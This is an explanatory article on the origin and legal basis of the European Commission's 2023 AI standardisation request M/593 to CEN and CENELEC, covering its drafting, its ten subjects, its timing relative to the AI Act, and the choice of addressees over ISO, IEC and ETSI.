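# Origin and legal basis of the European Commission's AI standardisation request M/593 to CEN and CENELEC

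## What a standardisation request is, and how one could precede the AI Act

M/593 is the reference number of a decision in which the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), asked two standards organisations to write European standards on artificial intelligence (AI). The Commission adopted it on 22 May 2023 as Implementing Decision C(2023) 3215 and addressed it to CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and its sister body for electrical technology, CENELEC (the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation). Both are private organisations that work through national standards bodies. The decision's full title, which the standards seller iTeh reproduces in *M/593*, names no law and ends with the words "in support of Union policy on artificial intelligence". The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, was then a proposal that the Commission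 had published in April 2021. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than fourteen months after the request.

The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, dataset quality and governance, record keeping through logs, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management by providers, and conformity assessment (the procedures for checking that a system meets its requirements). It kept the same ten subjects when it replaced M/593 in June 2025 with a new *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025).

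A decision of this kind is called a standardisation request. It used to be called a "mandate", hence the M. According to the European Commission's *Vademecum on European standardisation in support of Union legislation and policies* (2015), Commission staff assign the informal number after notifying the standards organisations, and a request addressed only to those organisations is not published in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Around 20% of European standards and similar documents originated in such requests, according to a European Parliament summary, *European standardisation* (2015).

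### Laws set the requirements, standards supply the detail

EU product law has divided the work between legislators and standards bodies since a Council resolution of 7 May 1985 on a "new approach" to technical harmonisation. Legislation sets essential requirements, meaning the level of safety or other protection a product must reach, and standards bodies work out technical ways of reaching it. Under the resolution, Commission requests were meant to guarantee the quality of the resulting standards.

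The legislature is supposed to make the political decisions, leaving the standards bodies with work that the European Commission describes as purely technical. Part I of the Commission's Vademecum (2015) the counts a limit on a person's exposure to a hazard as a political decision. It gives the example of the machinery directive, which sets no limit values for noise emissions and does not let standards bodies set them either.

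A standard written under this system gains legal effect in stages. The Commission sends its request, and the organisation has one month to accept or refuse. If it accepts, it drafts and adopts the standard by its own procedures. The Commission and the organisation then assess whether the text complies with the request. If the standard also satisfies the legal requirements it is meant to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, a step usually called citation. The Commission described the same sequence of request, drafting, review and citation for AI standards in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry.

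Once the standard is cited, a product that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer can usually refer to the standard in its technical documentation instead of justifying each design choice separately. It must still work out which requirements apply to its product, and it can choose to prove compliance without following the standard.

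### The power in Article 10(1)

The Commission's power to make requests comes from *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* of the European Parliament and Council (2012), the EU's general law on standardisation. In the wording that applied on 22 May 2023, Article 10(1) allowed the Commission to ask one or more of the three European standardisation organisations, CEN, CENELEC and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), for a document within a set deadline. The Commission had to specify what the document must contain and stay within the powers that the EU treaties confer. The resulting standards had to be market-driven, rest on consensus, and take account of the public interest and the policy objectives stated in the request.

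Nothing in that list requires a law to exist already. Article 10 is in Chapter III, whose heading supports this reading by referring to standards "in support of Union legislation and policies". Article 1 uses the same phrase to describe the subject of the whole Regulation. The Vademecum states expressly that the Commission may issue requests in support of Union policies where there is no Union legislation.

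What the Commission may ask for is a separate matter, and here the definitions in Article 2 of Regulation 1025/2012 become important:

- A European standard is a technical specification that a European standardisation organisation adopts as a standard, for repeated or continuous use. Compliance is voluntary.
- A harmonised standard is a European standard that such an organisation adopts at the Commission's request "for the application of Union harmonisation legislation", that is, of EU laws that set common rules in place of differing national ones.
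- A European standardisation deliverable is any other technical specification that one of these organisations adopts for repeated or continuous use. It too is voluntary.

A harmonised standard is therefore one kind of European standard. Article 10(1) mentions only European standards and deliverables. Harmonised standards appear later, in Article 10(6), which requires the Commission to cite them once they satisfy the law they are meant to support.

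Article 10 now includes two amendments that did not apply when the Commission adopted M/593 on 22 May 2023. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* of the European Parliament and Council (2022) allows the Commission to request standards only from organisations where representatives of national standards bodies alone decide whether to accept a request, open the necessary work items or adopt the standard. This amendment entered into force in January 2023 but applied only from 9 July 2023, seven weeks after the Commission adopted M/593. The second amendment, published in the Official Journal on 23 May 2023, added Article 10(7), on the citation of certain European standards for general product safety.

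### A request that rested on policy

A harmonised standard needs both a Commission request and harmonisation legislation that the standard helps apply. In May 2023 the Commission could make a request, but the AI Act could not yet serve as that legislation because the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating it. The Commission therefore left the word "harmonised" out of its request. Article 1 of the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), circulated for comment that December, asks for "new European standards or European standardisation deliverables" in support of safe and trustworthy AI. The adopted title replaced the reference to safe and trustworthy AI with "Union policy on artificial intelligence". In 2025, the Commission described M/593 as a request for European standards and deliverables on the technical areas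 of the proposed Act, "thus supporting the Union policy" on AI.

According to the Vademecum, a standardisation request may rest on legislation, on established policy set out in non-legislative documents, or on both. The December 2022 draft had such a policy to support. It cites the EU's 2018 AI strategy and a package of April 2021, which contained a policy communication, a plan coordinated with the Member States and the proposed Act. It also cites the Commission's annual work programme for standardisation, which had announced the request in February 2022. The policy was closely tied to the proposed Act, though. The draft's stated purpose is to prepare the technical ground for "the future AI Act", and it directs the standards bodies to the risks of the systems that the Commission's proposal classed as high-risk.

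When the Commission bases a request on policy because there is no sectoral law, it cannot ask for harmonised standards or for standards with a specific legal effect, according to the Vademecum. If CEN had finished a standard on risk management in late 2023, a company could have followed it, advertised the fact and written it into contracts. But the company could not have relied on it for a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Act did not yet exist. Article 40 of the Act as adopted attaches that presumption to harmonised standards whose references the Commission has published. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, likewise states in its brief on AI Act standards that they give the presumption provided that they appear in the Official Journal.

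Even if a European standard lacks this effect, national standards bodies must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw national standards that conflict with it. The Vademecum notes that the organisations' internal rules require this for every European standard. M/593 could thus have led to one set of AI standards across the EU even if the Act had failed in the Parliament.

A standard gives a presumption of conformity only if a law provides for it, whether or not it is a harmonised standard. Under the General Product Safety Directive of 2001, European standards outside the definition of harmonised standards could also give this presumption after citation, because the directive provided for it. In May 2023, no AI law gave standards this effect.

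The term "harmonised" has caused a good deal of confusion on this point. In March 2022 CEN and CENELEC themselves used it more loosely than Article 2 does, applying it also to standards that the Commission had requested but nobody intended for citation. In this looser sense, the word means only that the Commission requested the standard. Under the legal definition, the standard must also support a harmonisation law, so readers who know the definition will expect citation and a presumption of conformity to follow. The loose usage would make the standards requested in M/593 "harmonised" even though there was no harmonisation law for them to support.

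Other sources also conflate these stages. Three weeks after the request, Shrishak (2023) wrote for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, that companies satisfying "these standards" would count as having fulfilled the AI Act's requirements. That was a reasonable forecast, but as a description of M/593 it omits the adoption of the Act, a request for harmonised standards under it, and citation. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* likewise presents the May 2023 request as one for harmonised standards. In a later article, CEN and CENELEC staff members Amirifar and Collot describe it more precisely as a request for "dedicated European Standards" made before the Act was adopted.

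### Did the request anticipate the legislature?

Article 10(1) gave the Commission the power to make an early request, but it is less clear whether the Commission should have used that power. The Parliament and the Council decide what providers of AI systems must do. If the Commission bases a request on its own proposal, the standards bodies start working from rules that the Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed. By the time the two institutions agree on the rules, the standards bodies already have drafts, committees and habits of thought that suit the Commission's version.

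The Commission's own handbook, the Vademecum, strongly supports this objection. Part II allows preparation to start while a law is under negotiation, and even allows the Commission to adopt a request before the law is formally approved, because this saves time. But a "stable legislative text" must be available before the Commission closes its consultations and starts its internal clearance of the draft request. A footnote defines this as a text whose provisions the Council and the Parliament have already agreed on, so that the final content is known and only the formalities remain. If there is doubt about the nature of the legal requirements, the preparation phase "must not be closed". For laws still under discussion, Part I suggests preliminary work that does not require a request, such as studies and gap analyses.

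The AI Act did not meet that condition in May 2023. In its January 2024 decision setting up the European AI Office, the European Commission dated the political agreement to 8 December 2023, more than six months after M/593.

The Vademecum is staff guidance, and Article 10 contains no such condition, so the Commission arguably stayed within its legal power but departed from its own advice on how to use it. One could also argue that the condition concerns requests in support of legislation, whereas M/593 supported a policy. This is only partly convincing, because the passage opens by referring to "Union legislation or policy" still under consideration on the basis of a Commission proposal, which describes the AI request rather well.

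The European Commission was later more cautious with the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Its *Draft standardisation request to European Standards Organisations* (2024) also appeared before the law was adopted, and its title also referred to "Union policy". But the Parliament and the Council had by then reached political agreement, so the draft could refer throughout to an "agreed" Act. The Commission adopted the final *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) on 3 February 2025, more than three months after the date of the Act.

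There was still a case for making the request early, because standards take years to develop and companies would need them when the Act's obligations began to apply. Bitkom's *Standardisation Request AI*, a position paper by the German digital industry association, welcomed a request made in parallel with the negotiations for this reason. The association hoped that harmonised standards would then be ready for citation in time.

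The Commission responds to the worry about the legislature in recital 15 of the December 2022 draft, where it acknowledges that negotiations on the Act are under way and states that it may amend the request after adoption to ask for harmonised standards. This answers the legal side of the objection, because nobody could gain a presumption of conformity from the Commission's version of the rules, and the Parliament and the Council remained free to change every requirement. To obtain standards with legal effect, the Commission would have to propose a new decision and put it to a vote of the Member States.

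The reply is weaker on practical matters. The recital provides that any future harmonised standards "should build on the work done" under the request, so the early drafts were meant to carry over. It says that the Commission "may" amend the request, whereas the Vademecum advises that it should do so whenever a change in the law affects the need for standards. The Parliament, the half of the legislature with most reason to complain, has no say in the Member States' vote.

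An early request also makes it harder to keep standards bodies from making political choices. Under the recitals of Regulation 1025/2012, essential requirements should be "precisely defined" so that those bodies do not misinterpret them. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the proposed Act and the draft request both linked standards to fundamental rights without guidelines on how the two relate. Waiting for the final Act might not have closed this gap, since the proposal had it too, but the standards bodies could then have worked from any more precise requirements the legislature added.

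When the Commission revisited the request in June 2025, it went further than recital 15 had foreseen. It found that aligning the technical requirements with the final Act required such extensive changes that it repealed M/593 and issued a new request, this time for harmonised standards, "in continuation of the work" already begun.

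## Preparing and drafting the request, 2018 to 2023

Preparing M/593 took almost five years. In June 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to help carry out the AI strategy it had published that April. The group wrote *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. In the December 2022 draft of the request, the Commission acknowledged that the requirements for high-risk systems in its proposed AI Act built on the group's work. The subjects of M/593 therefore come partly from ethics advice, which the Commission turned into proposed legal requirements and then into a list of standards.

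CEN and CENELEC began preparing in December 2018, when they set up a Focus Group on AI to consider whether the field needed its own technical committee. The European Commission's rolling plan for ICT standardisation lists two publications by the group, a roadmap for AI standardisation and a response to the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. CEN and CENELEC then disbanded the group and passed its papers to JTC 21, their new joint technical committee on AI.

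JTC 21 started work on 1 June 2021, less than six weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April. Denmark's national standards body runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022). The committee's early projects dealt with conformity assessment, natural language processing and "AI-enhanced nudging", the use of AI to steer people's choices. Of these, only conformity assessment reappeared in the Commission's request. In *European standardization in support of the European Artificial Intelligence regulation* (2022), the committee's vice-chair, Bezombes, described the AI Act as the committee's first focus and counted language processing and nudging among its broader concerns.

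The Commission also needed to know which standards already existed. *AI Watch* (Nativi and De Nigris, 2021), a technical report for the JRC, mapped existing AI standards against the proposed Act. This was the kind of preliminary study recommended in the Vademecum. The rolling plan included a request for the JRC to follow this with an analysis of gaps, so that standards bodies could plan their work around them.

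In the rolling plan, the Commission announced a "first" request for 2022 and named the likely areas, which already covered all ten subjects of M/593. It formally announced the request on 2 February 2022 in the annual Union work programme for European standardisation, as point 63 in a table of "standardisation urgencies". That heading refers to the standardisation strategy, in which the Commission promised to act on the urgencies "imminently" and to provide funding for the work.

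An entry in the work programme lets the standards organisations plan their resources and open talks with the Commission. The Commission may issue an urgent request without one. But Part I of the Commission's Vademecum treats the programme as particularly important when a request is based on policy, because the programme gives the Member States a chance to comment before drafting begins.

### A plan for two requests

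On 21 March 2022, the members of JTC 21 learned of a two-phase plan. In the first phase, CEN and CENELEC would write a coherent set of AI standards that the Commission did not intend to cite in the Official Journal. The Commission would then issue a second request for standards suitable for citation.

The plan was meant to save time, because in mid-2022 CEN and CENELEC expected that companies would have to comply with the Act from late 2024 or early 2025. In a later presentation on JTC 21's work, CEN-CENELEC said harmonised standards usually take three to five years to develop. To finish by early 2025 at that pace, work should have started between early 2020 and early 2022, so even a request in 2022 would have been late. The expected compliance date proved too optimistic, as the Act did not enter into force until August 2024.

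Other participants understood the plan in the same way. Frost, who chaired the group that coordinates ETSI's work on AI, told ETSI members that the Commission did not expect harmonised standards "at this stage", but that the work could contribute to them later (Frost, 2022, *Standardization request in support of safe & trustworthy artificial intelligence*).

In practice the two phases were hard to keep apart. In October 2022 Bezombes showed a timeline with a single period for the "development of harmonised standards", although the request then in preparation did not ask for any. The second request was on the same chart, with a question mark. Planning this way made sense because few experts would volunteer to write the same standard twice. It also meant that JTC 21 was in effect already writing the standards for the AI Act, even if they had a different legal name in the first phase.

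### How the Commission negotiates a draft

The Commission department responsible for a policy drafts the request. For AI this was the directorate-general for digital policy, DG CNECT, whose address appears as the contact point on the December 2022 draft. Another department, DG GROW, coordinates all standardisation requests and chairs the Committee on Standards, where Member State representatives vote on them.

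According to Part II of the European Commission's Vademecum, staff should submit a request for adoption only when they are confident that the standards organisations will accept it. If every organisation that receives a request rejects it, the Commission has to reopen the consultations or obtain the technical specifications by another route the law allows, and cannot simply negotiate changes to the text.

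The Commission is therefore supposed to agree the technical content and deadlines with the organisations before it starts its inter-service consultation, in which other Commission departments comment. If the organisations cannot do the work, preparation must stop. This arrangement gives them considerable influence over the request, since a text they dislike should never reach the Member States for a vote, but they have no say over the legislation itself.

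Commission staff negotiate with the central secretariats of the standards organisations and are told to avoid direct talks with technical committees. JTC 21 would write the standards, but it could not negotiate the request. CEN and CENELEC instead use a temporary group for each request, the Standardization Request Ad Hoc Group. Its tasks, as listed in the training document CEN-CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026), are to:

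- provide coordinated input while the Commission drafts the request;
- point out anything that could endanger acceptance, such as the content, the deadlines or a lack of resources;
- consider comments and build a common CEN and CENELEC position;
- develop a consensus on acceptance or rejection for the technical boards, the bodies that take the decision;
- prepare a checklist.

The list dates from 2026, but CEN and CENELEC gave their 2022 group on AI a similar role. The same group helps shape a request and later advises on whether to accept it. It has months to remove anything its members would reject before it gives that advice, so acceptance reflects the negotiations more than the final text.

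The Commission must also consult experts from the Member States and EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. The Vademecum calls these organisations "weaker stakeholders" because they often lack the money and staff to take part in every stage of standards work. Their special status does not entitle them to vote on standards. For the AI request, the Commission drew its national experts from an advisory body, the Multi-stakeholder Platform on ICT standardisation.

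Organisations that specialise in fundamental rights are not among the four groups. The rules allowed the Commission to consult them but did not require it to, even though the request was partly about protecting fundamental rights.

### The first draft and the trade unions' comments

The Commission issued its first draft on 20 May 2022 and sent it to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. According to Frost, they had until 30 June to comment.

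The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) was a member of the ad hoc group on AI. CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request* reports that ETUC submitted comments before the group's first meeting on 10 June. The group received so many comments that it scheduled three more meetings that month to resolve them. It planned to send the Commission a consolidated response by the end of June.

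The report shows how ETUC's views reached the Commission by this route but does not describe what ETUC asked for, so readers cannot tell from it whether the unions changed anything. ETUC could put its case to the group, but the group then had to form a common position for CEN and CENELEC and could easily drop a point that other members opposed. The Commission must also consult the EU-funded stakeholder organisations directly, which gives some protection against this.

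The first draft and the December 2022 draft covered the same ten subjects. Bezombes listed all ten in October, when CEN and CENELEC had only the first draft. His timeline also gave the date 31 October 2024, whereas the December draft set a deadline of 31 January 2025. If the 2024 date came from the first draft, the standards bodies had gained three months. The cybersecurity section must also have changed, because the December draft refers to the proposed Cyber Resilience Act, which the Commission did not publish until September 2022. The Commission also removed ETSI from the addressees.

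### The December 2022 draft

The European Commission published the draft in its notification system on 5 December 2022. Article 12 of Regulation 1025/2012 requires it to announce possible future requests there, so that people with no direct contact with the negotiators can also respond. The Commission asked for feedback by 3 January 2023, which left 29 days, including Christmas and New Year.

The timing made it hard for outsiders to have much influence, because under the Vademecum the Commission should by this point have been close to agreeing the content and deadlines with the standards organisations. The cover sheet was also uninviting. It stated that the information was "intended only for the Member State or entity to which it is addressed" and might be confidential, although the Vademecum says that drafts in the notification system should not be classified as confidential.

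The Council and the Parliament were still forming their positions on the AI Act. According to a note by the Council of the EU (2023), the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, the day after the notification. The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, three weeks after the Commission had adopted M/593.

The draft consisted of a short decision and two annexes. Annex I listed the ten subjects with their deadlines, and Annex II described what the standards had to contain:

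| Subject | Main content required by the December 2022 draft |
|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process throughout the system's life to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Data | Procedures for collecting and preparing data and for dealing with bias; representative, relevant, complete and correct datasets |
| Record keeping | Automatic logs that make the system's operation traceable |
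| Transparency | Designs that help users understand the output; instructions suited to professional and lay users |
| Human oversight | Measures that the provider builds into the system or identifies for the user to apply |
| Accuracy | An appropriate level of accuracy; ways for providers to declare metrics and levels |
| Robustness | Protection against errors and faults, including feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale |
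| Cybersecurity | Protection against attacks, such as tampering with training data |
| Quality management | An internal system for continuous compliance, including monitoring after sale |
| Conformity assessment | Procedures for checks by the provider or an outside body; criteria for the competence of assessors |

These subjects closely follow the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. The recitals list the proposal's requirements, and each has a matching standard except technical documentation, which has no entry of its own.

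The Commission mainly wanted "horizontal" standards, which would apply to every kind of AI system its proposal classed as high-risk. For example, a system that sorts job applications and one that controls a machine would follow the same basic standard on risk management. CEN and CENELEC could add "vertical" specifications for particular systems or sectors where the risks made them necessary.

Annex II covers procedures in detail but specifies little about how safe or accurate a system must be. It calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy" without indicating what would be appropriate for a medical or recruitment system, for example. One of the few concrete rules was that oversight measures for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, had to provide for at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acted on it. Elsewhere JTC 21 would have to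 decide how much protection was enough, which is arguably a political choice, or write standards that left the decision to providers.

All ten subjects had the same deadline, 31 January 2025. CEN and CENELEC had to submit a work programme within four months of adoption and a first progress report within ten. Further reports were due every six months, although the Vademecum's model request provides for only one a year. The decision was to expire on 30 November 2025.

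With adoption on 22 May 2023, this timetable would have left just over 20 months to write the standards. The Vademecum requires realistic deadlines, but standards usually take three to five years. CEN and CENELEC had presumably discussed the date with the Commission beforehand, but the schedule left almost no room for the disagreements that a new field was likely to produce.

### Fundamental rights, small firms and civil society

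The December draft required CEN and CENELEC to involve small and medium-sized firms and civil society organisations, and to gather expertise on fundamental rights. The two standards bodies had to describe their plans for this in the work programme and give evidence in their reports of what they had done. The standards also had to take account of the costs for small firms, especially in quality management and conformity assessment.

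The Vademecum helps to explain why these duties are mostly about reporting. A request must respect the standards organisations' own rules on consensus and adoption. It must not repeat duties on stakeholder participation already in Regulation 1025/2012, but it may require special reports on how the organisations fulfil them. The Commission could therefore ask CEN and CENELEC to show that they had involved consumer groups, but could not use the request to give those groups a vote.

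The provision on fundamental rights went further than the usual arrangements, because experts in this field do not necessarily belong to any of the four stakeholder groups that the EU funds. But the draft did not specify how many experts to involve, who would choose them or what would happen if the other participants ignored their advice. CEN and CENELEC could have met the duty by inviting a few specialists to meetings. Read strictly, "appropriate involvement" would have required more, but the Commission would have had to insist on it when it reviewed the reports.

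### From the draft to the adopted decision

The Commission adopted the request 24 weeks after the notification. This was not especially slow, since the Vademecum gives four months as an optimistic minimum from the start of the inter-service consultation to the final notification of the standards organisations.

The European Commission kept much of the draft's design in the adopted request. *Igniting the Path to Trustworthy AI*, by the law firm CMS, describes the adopted decision as a request for new European standards or European standardisation deliverables, the same wording as in the draft. The decision that replaced M/593 in 2025 mentions the requirements in Annex II of M/593 and a "semestrial" report by CEN and CENELEC, so the Commission seems to have kept both the annex and the six-monthly reporting.

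The deadline of 31 January 2025, the expiry date and the precise duties on fundamental rights, small firms and civil society given here come from the December 2022 draft. The Commission could still change them before adoption, so the final terms of M/593 may differ.

Published extracts of the adopted decision show a few changes from the draft. The new title refers to Union policy, so it fits the legal basis better than the old one. The Commission also made the definition of accuracy slightly firmer. In a footnote to the draft, it wrote that accuracy "should be understood" as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. It changed this to "shall be understood" in the adopted text, which Shrishak quotes. In both versions, the Commission warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, the share of cases that a system gets right, which is only one possible measure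 of performance.

If 10 out of 1,000 patients have cancer and a system declares all 1,000 healthy, its statistical accuracy is 99%, but it has missed every case. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had criticised the proposed AI Act in early 2022 for relying on such accuracy metrics. Shrishak, writing for the Council, welcomed the Commission's definition of accuracy as an improvement but still found the term misleading. A reader who sees "accuracy" on a product's label is unlikely to look up the definition in the annex to a standardisation request.

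The Commission kept a sentence from the draft saying that the public interest "should take a prominent role" in the work, though it moved from recital 13 to recital 14. Shrishak doubted that the Commission could check whether standards bodies were upholding the public interest when some participants had business models that might conflict with it. The December draft only partly addressed this concern. CEN and CENELEC were to monitor the process themselves and report any "undue interference" to the Commission.

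## Why the request went to CEN and CENELEC and not to ISO, IEC or ETSI

When the Commission prepared its request, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) already had a joint committee on AI, SC 42. According to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, SC 42 is the most active committee in the field. The Commission had no legal power to address the request to ISO or IEC, but it could address ETSI and did so in its first draft.

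### The legal limit on addressees

Article 10(1) of Regulation 1025/2012 allows the Commission to make requests only to European standardisation organisations, and the Regulation recognises just three: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The European Parliament's *European standards and European standardisation deliverables* (2022) describes them as having an "exclusive role" in this work. The Commission can update the list if one of them changes its name or structure, but cannot use that power to add a worldwide body.

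An ISO text cannot become a harmonised standard until a European standardisation organisation adopts it, so the Commission would still have needed such an organisation if it had made an informal arrangement with ISO.

The EU also has much less control over the worldwide bodies. *European standardization in flux*, a 2026 study by Hennessy and Mügge in the Journal of Standardisation, compares how the EU tries to steer CEN-CENELEC, ETSI and ISO-IEC. It draws on more than fifty documents and ten off-the-record interviews, so outsiders cannot check some of its evidence. Hennessy and Mügge point out that the three European organisations get their role from EU law, and that the EU could in principle withdraw it. If the EU stopped recognising ISO and IEC, those bodies would lose some standing but could continue their work.

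This difference affects who can take part. The EU-funded stakeholder organisations have a right to join CEN and CENELEC committees, while ISO and IEC committees decide case by case whether to admit them. Hennessy and Mügge cite an EU advisory forum's report that some of these ISO and IEC committees had turned away trade union, small business and environmental organisations. That is a good reason to prefer the European route for standards that affect fundamental rights, although the Commission did not give this reason in the request.

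### How far CEN and CENELEC could use international texts

CEN can adopt ISO standards under the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC can adopt IEC standards under the Frankfurt Agreement. The European and international organisations can approve a text at the same time, or the European one can adopt an existing international text with or without changes. CEN and CENELEC can also write their own "homegrown" standards and base parts of them on international ones.

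Adopting existing texts saves time, which mattered given the short deadline. But if CEN and CENELEC had adopted them freely, committees with members from the United States, China and Russia would in effect have written much of the detail of EU law. The Commission therefore allowed the use of international texts but attached conditions, which it changed from one version of the request to the next:

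| Version | Condition for using ISO and IEC standards |
|---|---|
| December 2022 draft, recital 7 | CEN and CENELEC may adopt them if they adapt them to the requirements of EU law |
| M/593, recital 8 | CEN and CENELEC may adopt them; any cooperation with ISO and IEC must produce standards fully in line with European values and particularities |
| 2025 decision, recital 16 | CEN and CENELEC may base harmonised standards on them only if they can ensure compatibility with the AI Act's purpose and approach |

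In the December 2022 draft, the European Commission also expected CEN and CENELEC to cooperate with ISO and IEC where international work was missing or inadequate. *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), the German text of M/593, makes this cooperation optional and describes the requested standards as strategically important for the Union.

The condition in M/593 is hard to apply. It is much less clear how an engineer would check a clause on data quality against "European values and particularities" than against a legal requirement. In May 2023 the Commission could not offer a precise test because the Parliament and the Council had not finished the Act.

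The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) sets a more usable test, requiring international texts to be consistent with the Act's definitions, objectives, requirements and obligations, and with EU values. Under Annex II, harmonised standards must not contradict the Act's definitions. If a standard's definition differs from the Act's without contradicting it, the standard must note the difference and state that the Act's definition prevails.

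### The policy reasons

In recital 13 of the December 2022 draft, the European Commission listed policy aims for the standards bodies to take into account. AI systems should be safe and respect fundamental rights and Union values. The standards should also promote investment and strengthen the Union's "digital sovereignty", roughly its ability to make its own decisions about technology. Another aim was global cooperation, if it was consistent with Union values and interests.

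The European Commission kept most of these aims in M/593 but removed digital sovereignty. It also removed the recital's instruction to report "undue interference" with its policy objectives. The Commission did not explain either change. Of these aims, digital sovereignty was the easiest to criticise as protectionist.

These aims came from a wider policy. In its Standardisation Strategy of 2 February 2022, the Commission complained that other regions were leading international committees in sensitive areas such as facial recognition and promoting technical solutions often incompatible with EU values and rules. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, lists better governance of the European system and stronger international leadership among the strategy's five priorities. Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner responsible for digital policy, said that standards for protecting data in AI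 "must be in line with EU democratic values", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

### An example: ISO/IEC 42001 and the meaning of "risk"

ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A company that followed the standard might seem to have met much of this requirement.

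The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had assessed the standard and found it unsuitable for Article 17. It cited "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and differences in the overall objective of the management systems.

Under the AI Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. International AI standards tend instead to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*.

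Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software wrongly marks down people whose employment record has a gap because of illness. If the company looks only at risks to its own objectives, it will ask whether the fault could make it lose customers or lead to lawsuits. Most applicants will never find out why they were rejected, so the risk may look small. Under the AI Act, the company has to consider the harm to the applicants, which is serious even if none of them complains.

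The company's management system would cover fair treatment of applicants only if the company chose to make it an objective, whereas the AI Act makes this protection compulsory.

The management systems also have different purposes. Hennessy and Mügge, who spoke to two members of JTC 21 about the standard, explain that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act covers products. A well-organised company can still sell a system trained on poor data. The quality management system that Article 17 requires has to help ensure that each high-risk system the company sells complies with the Act.

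The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 only as a sufficient way to meet Article 17, so the standard can still be useful for European work. The Joint Research Centre found some relevant clauses that a new European standard could reference. Hennessy and Mügge report that JTC 21's project on quality management builds on the international standard, and that there is work to amend that standard so that it fits the Act.

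ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, so the finding cannot have influenced M/593, but it illustrates the problem the Commission's conditions were meant to prevent.

How well international work fits depends on the subject. The Joint Research Centre thought that a planned ISO/IEC document on transparency could provide "a solid foundation", and that ISO's general guidance on conformity assessment was also useful. On risk management, it found that ISO and IEC take a very different approach to objectives and definitions. Hennessy and Mügge counted 82 AI standards that SC 42 had published or begun by November 2025. About 20 of these were also in JTC 21's plans as contributions to harmonised standards.

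### Why the Commission dropped ETSI

The May 2022 draft named CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, as Table.Media's *AI* (2022) reported. According to Frost, all three had told the Commission that the work was within their competence. In December the Commission mentioned only the competence of CEN and CENELEC and addressed the draft to them alone.

Companies take part in CEN and CENELEC through national standards bodies, but they can join ETSI directly. ETSI has more than 900 members worldwide. The members decide what ETSI works on and adopt its standards, as Pinsent Masons explains.

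The Commission criticised this arrangement in the 2022 Standardisation Strategy. It singled out ETSI for giving "uneven voting power" to certain corporate interests, and said that some multinationals had more votes than the bodies representing all stakeholders. According to the European Business Review, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, gave the example of ETSI rejecting a request to include Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, in smartphones.

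On the same day as the strategy, the Commission proposed the amendment that became Regulation 2022/2480. Under the regulation, national standards bodies make the decisions on requested standards, from accepting the request to adopting the text. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that these bodies were "best placed" to ensure that the Union's interests and values were considered. Companies from outside the EU can still help draft the standards. National bodies from other countries can also take part in decision-making, but they cannot block a decision supported by the national bodies of the EU and the European Economic Area (EEA).

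The new rule applied only from 9 July 2023, so it did not prevent the Commission from addressing the request to ETSI in May. The delay gave the organisations time to change their procedures, which CEN and CENELEC also had to do. They applied the new procedure to requested work launched from 10 July, as CEN-CENELEC (2023) announced.

The Commission did not explain in either the December draft or M/593 why it had dropped ETSI. Others inferred the reason from its earlier criticism of ETSI. ActuIA, a French trade publication, pointed to the Commission's complaints that ETSI was open to foreign influence and slow to reform. Hennessy and Mügge write that the Commission "deliberately demoted" ETSI, but their source is a news report.

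The governance explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the timing, because the Commission had published its criticism in February 2022 and still included ETSI in the May draft. A simpler explanation also leaves the change between May and December unexplained. CEN and CENELEC had a joint AI committee, JTC 21, whereas ETSI's AI work was spread across many groups and mostly concerned telecommunications and cybersecurity, but JTC 21 had existed since June 2021.

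In February 2025 the Commission addressed its request under the Cyber Resilience Act to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. By then ETSI had changed its rules to strengthen the role of national standards bodies in work on harmonised standards. Yet the Commission left ETSI out again when it replaced the AI request that June. Concerns about voting can hardly explain this, so the Commission probably wanted JTC 21 to continue the work it had started.

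### The role left to ETSI

ETSI kept some influence over the AI standards. In the December 2022 draft of the request, the European Commission required CEN and CENELEC to consult ETSI while preparing their work programme and to discuss how it could contribute to the cybersecurity standard, the security parts of the other standards and any specifications for particular sectors. If the three could not agree, the work programme had to give the reasons. CEN and CENELEC remained responsible for the result.

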